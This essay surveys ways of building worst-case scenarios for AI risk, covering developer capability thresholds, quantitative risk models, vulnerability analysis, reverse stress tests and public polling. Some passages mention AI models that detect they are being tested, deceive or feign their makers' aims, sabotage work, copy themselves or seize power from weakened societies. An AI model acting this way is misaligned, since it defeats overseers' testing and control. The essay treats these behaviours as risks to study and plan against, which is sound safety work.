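A model's test score does not show how much harm will follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers set thresholds for abilities, which are only the source of the risk, and overlook factors such as how attackers behave and whom they target. It proposes estimating the risk itself. For each scenario, analysts estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They do this first for a world with little or no AI. Experts then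 judge how a given test score would change each quantity, and a computer simulation combines their answers into a range of possible losses.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 criminal groups each attempt 5 cyber attacks a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $20 million a year. An AI model that doubles the success rate raises this to $40 million. If the model also makes attacks so easy that 200 groups take part, expected damage rises to $400 million. A test of the model's hacking ability would give the same score whether 20 or 200 groups took part.

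A regulator could compare such a figure with a fixed limit, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But AI has no comparable record of accidents. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on harm from AI to check their models against, and they rely on experts' estimates instead. They have tested the method mainly on cyber attacks. For a catastrophe without precedent, the experts would have even less evidence for their estimates.

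Thresholds also take more account of circumstances than the objection implies. Anthropic's biology thresholds specify who is using the model and what those people lack. Its threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their assigned work applies only when people rely heavily on a system and give it access to sensitive assets. Meta's 2025 framework went further and started from catastrophic outcomes. Karnofsky agrees that danger also depends on society's defences, since strict controls on DNA synthesis might stop a would-be attacker who had excellent advice. He still thinks it prudent to prepare for abilities that could arrive suddenly in the world as it is.

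Developers have done little of the modelling that would link abilities to harm. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median was 16 percent for identifying risks, which includes risk modelling, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would reach only 47 percent. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning. Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers may therefore be unable to show that their thresholds are in the right place.

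Outsiders also cannot easily compare one company's thresholds with another's. In 2024, OpenAI graded abilities from "low" to "critical", Anthropic used numbered safety levels, and Google DeepMind had "critical capability levels" but chose the safeguards for each level case by case. All three had a threshold similar to Karnofsky's weapons tripwire, but if one model was rated "high" and another had reached level 3, a reader could not tell from those labels which was more dangerous. Anthropic has since stopped using its levels to define future safeguards, so even its own policies are hard to compare across the years.

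Stelling and colleagues point out that the scores should be read with the field's youth in mind. The scores reflect what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. Companies could also improve without new science, since one that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. For comparability, Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

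### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

Testing works best when abilities grow smoothly. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that nobody could yet predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the number with a more general requirement. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but a sudden jump in abilities would violate that assumption.

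Mowshowitz has the same worry about the biology tests. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold. He would like to know which result would have changed the decision on Mythos 5.2. He expects a model to make a leap one day and is not convinced that these tests will catch it in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's judgment depended heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat often, and Mythos 5.2 came only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. The models' own behaviour also makes testing harder. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

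Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has one for the automation of AI research because such automation could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it has been difficult to apply.

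In November, Anthropic gave two answers within a day on whether it had met the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not, though it was uncertain. In an amended prospectus for investors, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one answer concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with the models it had. He cites an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. These figures don't settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, but a developer that applied Karnofsky's safety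 margin would act on them without waiting for proof.

Developers can also move a threshold as they approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes resisting this by acting on the commitments people might have written several years ago. In 2020 someone might have promised a pause if AI systems showed signs of deception or only pretended to share their makers' aims. Because models have since done so, or come close, the essay argues that developers should pause now. But early triggers can be badly chosen. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded a threshold for AI systems that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards. Outsiders have trouble telling such a correction from a retreat unless the company gives its reasons, as Anthropic does in a published changelog. Stelling and colleagues found that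 some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

### Threats without a threshold

The problem of unawareness also applies to testing, because a developer can test only for abilities that someone has thought of. Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and they concentrated on established categories such as weapons and cyber attacks. Karnofsky concedes that risks nobody has yet imagined may matter more than the ones in today's policies. He answers that some safeguards, above all strong security for model weights, would help against many threats, including some that nobody has foreseen.

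Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also helps a little. Faster progress could bring unfamiliar dangers as well as familiar ones, so crossing the threshold is a warning even to people who can't say what is coming. But the warning works only for dangers that arrive with a jump in ability. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit a small number of large catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. For that kind of harm, he says, it may be best to notice what is going wrong and react. For example, thousands of small frauds with cloned voices could make people stop trusting phone calls from their families, even if no model had crossed a threshold.

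## Defining the worst case by human and social vulnerabilities

Planners can define a worst case by starting from existing human and social weaknesses. For example, cloned voices are useful to fraudsters because people trust a familiar voice on the telephone, as they did long before voice models existed. Planners list what a society can't do without, such as clean water, working payments or trusted elections, and ask how each could fail. The worst of those failures is their worst case. They consider future AI capabilities later, when they ask what might cause that failure.

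The main advantage of starting with vulnerabilities is that planners can examine them today. Engineers can inspect a waterworks' control software and count the hospitals that depend on a single supplier, but nobody can inspect an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Many weaknesses also change slowly. An electricity grid takes decades to rebuild, while an AI company may release several models in a year.

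Different hazards can also expose the same weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Nobody had attacked the software, but an AI-assisted attack through it might have looked much the same to passengers. An airline that can operate for two days without those computers is better prepared for the next outage, whether a mistake, a criminal or an AI system causes it. Like an if-then commitment, this preparation doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, and the airline can do it without an AI company's help.

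Every society has far more weaknesses than it can repair, and a new AI capability may reveal some that nobody had listed. Planners therefore need a way to decide which weaknesses matter.

### What the formula can tell a planner

Three scholars of law and policy, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, offer one. They complain that research on existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or permanent ruin, concentrates on spectacular hazards. They propose a formula with two more factors:

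existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their shorthand, the hazard is what kills us and the vulnerability is how we die. Exposure is the contact between them.

Because the factors multiply, reducing one helps even if another is unknown. Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year on water plants. In 40 percent of cases they can reach the control system through the internet, and a quarter of the plants they reach stop working. The expected number of failures is 200 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 20 a year. Disconnecting half of the reachable plants from the internet cuts this to 10. If AI enables criminals to attempt ten times as many attacks, disconnecting the same plants cuts expected failures from 200 to 100. The planner doesn't need to forecast the number of attacks to know that disconnecting the plants would halve the expected failures.

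This reasoning assumes the factors are independent, but with AI they may not be. A more capable model might find flaws in software that had seemed sound, so half of the plants fail instead of a quarter. Criminals who can no longer get in through the internet may bribe an employee. The planner also needs a rough idea of the total number of failures to decide how much to spend, since preventing 10 failures a year justifies a smaller budget than preventing 100.

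Liu and colleagues accept that the formula helps little with a few enormous hazards. If a physics experiment could go wrong and make this part of space uninhabitable, stronger institutions would not help, and the only protection would be to prevent the experiment. An AI that could defeat every human defence would presumably belong in the same group.

At the other extreme, they argue that a minor hazard can cause a catastrophe if the system is fragile. Historians of collapsed civilisations often describe a long decline in which many small problems interact, followed by a shock that a healthier society would have survived. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are disasters of this kind. They still need a trigger, but a planner who looks only for hazards that are catastrophic in themselves will overlook them.

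### Weaknesses by neglect and by choice

Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities into four kinds, according to how people came to have them. Three correspond to omission, negligence and intention, which lawyers use to assign blame. Most of their examples concern dangers other than AI, so the last column applies each kind to AI.

| Kind | Origin | Example from Liu and colleagues | Applied to AI |
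|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, in this place and time | People constantly need food, water and air | A germ designed with AI can spread because human bodies are open to infection |
| Passive | Omission: nobody built a defence | There is no asteroid defence programme | Governments have no agreed procedure for shutting down an AI system that has escaped its developer's control |
| Active | Negligence: people built something carelessly or failed to repair it | Computers everywhere use chips with the same security flaws | Thousands of firms build on one AI model, so a trick that fools it works against all of them |
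| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness for a purpose | Intelligence services keep software flaws secret so that they can use them | A criminal's AI model finds one of those flaws |

A single attack can exploit more than one kind of vulnerability. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked computers across Britain's National Health Service and eventually cost it £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). It used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own operations until somebody leaked it. Microsoft had already published a patch, but many hospitals had not installed it. In these terms, the agency's choice to keep the flaw was an intentional vulnerability, and the hospitals' delay was an active one.

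The distinction helps show who could reduce each vulnerability. Legislators can't make people immune to infection, but they can require hospitals to install software patches or intelligence agencies to report the flaws they find. Liu and colleagues also separate physical weaknesses from institutional and cultural ones. Better software will not fix distrust of government, which may lead people to ignore an accurate warning.

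People sometimes have good reasons to accept a weakness. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans because people wanted to live there, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Likewise, a company may know the danger of giving an AI assistant access to all its email but do so because it saves hours of work. Removing a weakness means giving up whatever people gained from it. It may also create a new weakness, a problem that Liu and colleagues compare to an illness caused by the doctor.

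### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the weakness in how people govern the world as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If people could have made them in a kitchen from glass, metal and a battery, he doubts that civilisation would have survived.

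His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- the world has no reliable way of solving problems that need global cooperation;
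- people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

Whether a technology is a black ball therefore depends partly on the society that develops it. If DNA synthesis were strictly controlled, for example, an AI model that explained how to make a pandemic weapon might be only a grey ball. Planners can work on such controls without knowing which model will first make them necessary.

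The hypothesis is less helpful about how far precautions should go. It depends on the urn containing a black ball, and Bostrom argues only that nobody can be confident that it doesn't. Yet the remedies he considers include constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use both. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem with AI surveillance. It might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also show a totalitarian government whom to repress. It might also reveal where nuclear powers hide their weapons, which would weaken the deterrence that helps keep the peace.

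### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with a slower path to collapse. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions include misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions and economic instability, which researchers usually classify as ethical or social harms.

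For example, voice-cloning scams might lead people to ignore calls from their bank and their doctor. False news might make them doubt health officials, and repeated cyber attacks might use up hospitals' reserves of money and staff. None of this would be a catastrophe, but if a severe pandemic followed, the country would face it with fewer working hospitals and a public that ignored calls from doctors and doubted health officials.

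Damage from repeated shocks accumulates only if a society has not fully recovered from one shock when the next arrives. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies, but suggests that finding it would take historical precedents, expert judgment and continual monitoring. Without a known threshold, planners can't easily tell whether a society is halfway to collapse or going through a difficult decade from which it will recover.

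Bales gives reasons the repairs might fail. The argument concerns a "polycrisis", a set of crises that make each other worse, and has three steps: AI causes several distinct harms, these interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Most of the weight falls on the interaction. An emergency service that can deal with three incidents at a time will cope with two cyber attacks, or with two outbreaks of disease, but not with all four in the same week. Bales describes four ways in which harms from AI could reduce a society's ability to respond:

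- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Responding to constant attacks can exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 left Britain's health services with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people can shield themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

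From there Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could push organisations to hand over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody was really in charge. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to stop them.

Bales points out that an AI would need less ability to overpower a society already in crisis, especially one that had given AI systems much of its power. For planners who define their worst case by capability, this means a threshold set for a healthy society may be too high for a damaged one, even if nobody has improved the model.

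Bales argues that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. Bales deliberately leaves out most of what might go well. For example, AI could strengthen cyber defences as well as attacks, and a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Bales also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no single actor dominates the world early on. Someone who expects AI to improve much faster has less reason to worry about slow decline, because a decisive event might come first.

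### Which sectors look weakest

If damage can start almost anywhere, planners have to decide where to look first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each of 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and rated only the risks they knew about.

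The experts rated the information sector, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. They worried about disinformation and loss of privacy in the information sector, about fraud and insecure AI systems in finance, and about weapons, cyber attacks and dangerous AI capabilities in national security. Health care scored a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, farming, and the arts scored lower, mostly 2 or 3.

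One expert attributed the high scores to how deeply these sectors have built AI into important decisions, and the low-scoring sectors generally use less AI. The ranking therefore describes 2025 and could change quickly. A hospital that starts using AI to decide which patients to see first immediately becomes more vulnerable, even if AI itself hasn't advanced. This weakens the claim that vulnerabilities are more stable than capabilities, at least for weaknesses that people create by adopting AI. A sector with a low score may still be essential to the rest of society. Farming may be less vulnerable to AI than banking, but people need food more urgently than loans.

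Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable different groups are to AI risks. The experts rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as mostly minimally vulnerable. The experts agreed most often at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus in 81 percent of cases where a group's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

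The same experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. But a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which are hardly equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not match. They regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could settle it. This gives planners a reason to start with vulnerabilities, though not a conclusive one, because the study measured agreement about vulnerability and agreement about severity differently.

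The panel also had biases. Of the experts, 79 percent were from Europe or North America, and some had volunteered. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some of the risks were rated by as few as 34 experts.

The experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, and gave moderate responsibility at most to users and the public, who were the most vulnerable. Vulnerable people can't always protect themselves. A pensioner can do little about a cloned voice, for example, whereas an airline can prepare for an outage. Large companies do seem to notice their own weaknesses, though acknowledging a risk is far from reducing it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion study, compared these ratings with the risks that companies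 acknowledge, and reports that companies in more vulnerable sectors acknowledged more of them. Among the 100 largest companies, 67 percent of those in sectors extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity acknowledged that risk, compared with 17 percent in moderately vulnerable sectors.

### Working backwards from a failure

A planner may know that finance is vulnerable without knowing how large a shock it could withstand. Engineers approach such questions with a **fault tree**, which starts with a failure and works back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The failure goes at the top, and the events that could cause it go below, joined by "and" if all of them must happen and by "or" if one is enough. The engineers then break each event down in the same way until they reach simple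 faults.

Suppose a hospital loses its patient records if its main system and its backup both fail, or if the login service fails. Each record system has a 2 percent chance of a long failure in a given year, and the login service has a 0.1 percent chance. If these failures are independent, the chance that both record systems fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, and the total risk is about 0.14 percent. Now suppose both record systems run the same software, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that an attacker uses one flaw to disable them together. The total risk rises to about 0.64 percent, more than four times as much, and the backup provides much less protection than it seemed to.

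The hospital would need to forecast attackers' abilities to estimate that 0.5 percent. But the tree is useful without probabilities, because it shows which single faults are enough to cause the failure. Here they are the login service and the shared software flaw, so the hospital might begin by running its backup on different software.

Banks do something similar with a reverse stress test. In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor writes one scenario, often a deep recession, and every bank calculates how much capital it would lose. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In a reverse test, the supervisor sets the size of the loss, and each bank has to find events that would cause it.

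New Zealand's central bank ran a reverse stress test in 2024 that required banks to find plausible scenarios that would push their capital below the legal minimum (Adams-Kane, *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing*, 2024). Each bank modelled a scenario and adjusted its severity until it produced roughly the required loss. Several banks found that a combination of events was the most likely cause of such a loss, and most included some kind of geopolitical trouble. The scenarios often added secondary shocks such as cyber incidents or insurers withdrawing cover (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, *Geopolitical tensions highlighted as risk to financial stability*, 2024).

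The 13 banks imagined different triggers, including an earthquake, a volcanic eruption in Auckland, foot-and-mouth disease and another pandemic, but most of the loan losses came through a few channels, mainly unemployment and falling property prices. This pattern favors starting from vulnerabilities, since a bank can watch two channels more easily than every possible trigger. The breaking points still varied widely. Good Returns' *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers* (2024) reports that unemployment in the scenarios ranged from 8 to 18 percent, and remarks that 8 percent hardly looks severe when New Zealand's rate reached 11.2 percent in 1991.

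The European Central Bank repeated the exercise with 110 banks and published the results in July 2026 as *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cause a fixed loss of 300 basis points in its core capital ratio. For example, a bank whose core capital equalled 16 percent of its risk-weighted assets had to find a scenario that reduced this to 13 percent. Banks could not assume any new government rescue.

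The banks again produced a wide range of scenarios, including wars, sanctions and energy shortages, and listed the operational problems that might come with them. Eighty-six banks named cyber attacks, and 57 considered these the main problem. Some banks needed unusually large shocks to reach the target. The ECB says this could mean either that a bank is safe or that its model isn't sensitive enough to shocks. A planner who finds that a hospital could survive almost anything should likewise suspect that the analysis underestimates the effects of shocks.

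The ECB was most critical of the banks' rescue plans. In a crisis, 59 percent of the banks would cut or suspend dividends, 40 percent would sell loans or other assets, and 22 percent would raise new capital. Any one bank could probably do these things, but many would try to sell at once, and buyers would be scarce. Many banks also failed to model how a loss of capital can make it harder to borrow, although the two problems have usually occurred together in past crises. Plans for responding to an AI-assisted attack could also fail if a hundred hospitals all expected to call the same few repair firms.

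### A payments system under attack

The ECB chose its 300-basis-point loss based on past banking crises, in which the typical loss was somewhat smaller. For AI disasters, planners instead have to define the failure by asking what people could endure. British regulators already require banks to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service.

A toy example shows how far this can go without a forecast. Suppose that a country's payments system has failed if it is down for more than 72 hours, because by then many people can't buy food. Repairing each site that an attacker hits takes one team 30 hours, and the teams share the work evenly:

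downtime = sites hit × 30 hours ÷ repair teams

With two teams, an attack on four sites causes 60 hours of downtime, which people can endure, but an attack on five causes 75 hours, and the system fails. With four teams, the system survives an attack on nine sites and fails at ten. The planner can find the breaking point, and how adding teams raises it, without knowing anything about the attacker.

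But suppose the attacker can also double the repair time, perhaps by using AI to corrupt the backups.

| Repair teams | 30 hours to repair a site | 60 hours to repair a site |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails at 5 sites (75 hours) | Fails at 3 sites (90 hours) |
| 4 | Fails at 10 sites (75 hours) | Fails at 5 sites (75 hours) |

Against this attacker, four teams do no better than two did before, so the planner again needs some view of AI capability to decide whether four are enough. But the planner can now ask a security specialist whether anyone could soon hit five sites at once and corrupt their backups, which is a much narrower question than what AI will be able to do in three years.

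Real systems have too many parameters to fit in a small table. David Groves and Robert Lempert of RAND addressed this problem in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007), using California's long-term water planning as their case. In this method, called **scenario discovery**, analysts run a plan through many simulated futures, mark those in which it fails, have a computer search for a simple description of what the failures have in common, and use that description as the scenario.

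In the payments example, simulating the two-team plan for every combination of one to ten sites and repair times of 30, 45 or 60 hours gives 30 futures, and the system fails in 21 of them. Analysts judge a description by its coverage, which is the share of all failures it includes, and its density, which is the share of its included futures that are failures.

| Description | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
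|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 sites hit | 24 | 21 | 100% | 88% |
| At least 4 sites hit | 21 | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| At least 5 sites hit | 18 | 18 | 86% | 100% |

"At least four sites" looks like a good summary. It misses only one failure, in which the more capable attacker hits three sites and repairs take 60 hours. These percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities. The computer could not have found that failure if the analysts had not thought to vary the repair time.

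### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Among AI developers, Meta comes closest to working backwards from the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a new version of the company's 2025 framework. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, names eight such outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each one, Meta writes threat scenarios that could lead to it, works out which abilities an AI model would need in order to contribute, and tests its models for those abilities. Meta argues that the outcomes are more stable than the abilities of any particular model, though it expects to add and remove outcomes.

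One of the outcomes is a cheaper or easier cyber attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, an AI system helps someone break into a network with security typical for that type of organisation. The abilities to test for include mapping complex networks and writing malware that common defences miss. If a model could contribute substantially to the scenario, Meta rates it "high" risk and will not release it until safeguards reduce the risk.

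The word "typical" makes the rating depend on society's weaknesses as well as on the model. If most companies improved their security, a model now rated "high" might lose that rating. Meta measures capabilities, as other developers do, but it first states what harm those capabilities would have to cause and to whom.

Meta's treatment of loss of control relies even more on weak points. Much of what an uncontrolled AI might do may be impossible to foresee, so Meta asks which means of control would have to fail first rather than trying to list every possible action. It concentrates on testing an AI system before release and monitoring it in use. New abilities might appear faster than the company can test them, for instance, or a system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Meta assumes that if people lost control for good, a catastrophe would eventually follow, so it does not need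 to predict which one.

The framework has already affected releases. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) rated the model "high" risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta lists an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to describe a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The outcome must be catastrophic. It must be new, meaning that people could not achieve it with existing tools if they had no general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says it uses other safety processes for serious harms that develop gradually or that people can partly repair.

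These criteria make the framework easier to apply, but they leave out most of what worries Kasirzadeh and Bales. Mass fraud is on the list because victims could lose a great deal of money. A slow loss of trust in the telephone would not qualify, even if it eventually did more damage. Meta holds periodic workshops to identify new outcomes, but admits that it will miss some "unknown unknowns". Its own staff and invited experts attend those workshops, and the public may fear different disasters.

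## Using fears and imagined disasters as a source of scenarios

Planners can also base scenarios on people's fears. These are easy to collect and include disasters that have never happened, so scenarios based on them may go beyond the abilities that developers test for and the weak points that engineers can inspect.

A planner can treat a fear as evidence of what people value and could lose, as a scenario that nobody has observed, or as evidence that the disaster is likely. A fear may be useful in some of these ways and worthless in others. For example, a truck driver who dreads driverless trucks clearly values his job, and he may describe a future that no committee has considered. But nobody can tell from his dread whether driverless trucks will replace him by 2030.

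### What Americans say they fear

In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave that level of importance to protecting the country's workers, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation.

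These answers are useful as evidence of values. The public cares about lost jobs roughly as much as about lost control, but Meta's eight catastrophic outcomes, which cover cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, leave out unemployment. A government planner who leaves mass unemployment off the list needs a reason other than lack of public concern. People also differ over whether humans or AI agents are the greater danger. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

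The polls are much weaker evidence of likelihood because the answers depend on the wording. Besides Quinnipiac, at least three pollsters asked Americans about the end of humanity in 2026. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports a survey for Politico, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general.

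| Poll | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Jain, May to June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
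| YouGov, March | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully say they are "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, yet answer no when a pollster asks whether extinction is likely. Vaguer questions are even harder to use. In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63 percent of American adults agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", but they could have been thinking of a bad chatbot or of killer robots. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, though an attack might mean stolen passwords or a national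 blackout.

Many people also don't behave as if they believed their own answers. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. Some may have answered without much thought, while others may feel helpless, like Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

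### A bad day at the nuclear plant

The sociologist Lee Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, argues that people should think about worst cases more than they do. Most official planners ask how likely a nuclear plant is to melt down, whereas a "possibilistic" thinker asks what would happen if it did. Individuals think this way all the time. For example, a parent straps a baby into the car for a half-mile trip without first working out the odds of a crash.

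Clarke's main reason is that probabilities need data. Insurers can price car accidents because there are millions of them, but Clarke argues in a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, that large disasters are too rare to give a meaningful distribution. Clarke wants this way of thinking to complement probability. Clarke also maintains that fear and dread have become too rare, because worst cases are now so common in everyday life that they seem ordinary. Clarke thinks the public will take worst cases seriously enough only when it has better information and more credible warnings. The voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher fit this account fairly well.

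A hospital manager can use Clarke's question without a forecast. She can ask what her staff would do if the AI system that reads scans failed for two weeks, find that only three people could still read scans fast enough, and train more people. A reverse stress test is a stricter version of this exercise.

Deciding which possibilities deserve the effort is harder. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) points out that even when people can't assign reliable probabilities to future events, they can still judge some possible and others impossible. In climate science this rules out many scenarios, such as melting ice raising the sea further than all the world's ice would allow. Few AI scenarios can be ruled out as impossible, so a planner who asks only what is possible will end up with far more disasters than they can afford to prepare for.

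### Paying to avoid a shock

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it is and give too little attention to how likely it is. People who show this **probability neglect** do notice large differences in probability, but they respond to them much less than they should.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to state how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the bad outcome was losing $20. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

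| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

To avoid a risk of losing money, people were willing to pay roughly the expected loss. When the risk was of an electric shock, making it 99 times as likely raised the payment by less than half.

Sunstein got weaker results from a test closer to a real policy decision. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and half of the groups read a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from about $71 to $194, an increase of 173 percent. With the gruesome one, it rose from about $133 to $241, an increase of 81 percent. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference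 between the two increases was not statistically significant. Even students who read the plain description offered much less than ten times as much to remove the larger risk, so emotion is only part of the explanation. People have trouble telling small probabilities apart even without strong emotion.

Some effects of emotion are reasonable. A student may pay more to prevent a gruesome death because it is a worse death, and a planner should take that into account. Sunstein grants that people have good reasons to care whether a risk is unfairly distributed or causes special suffering. But he thinks that when ordinary people worry far more than experts about something, such as shark attacks or nuclear power, probability neglect is usually a large part of the reason.

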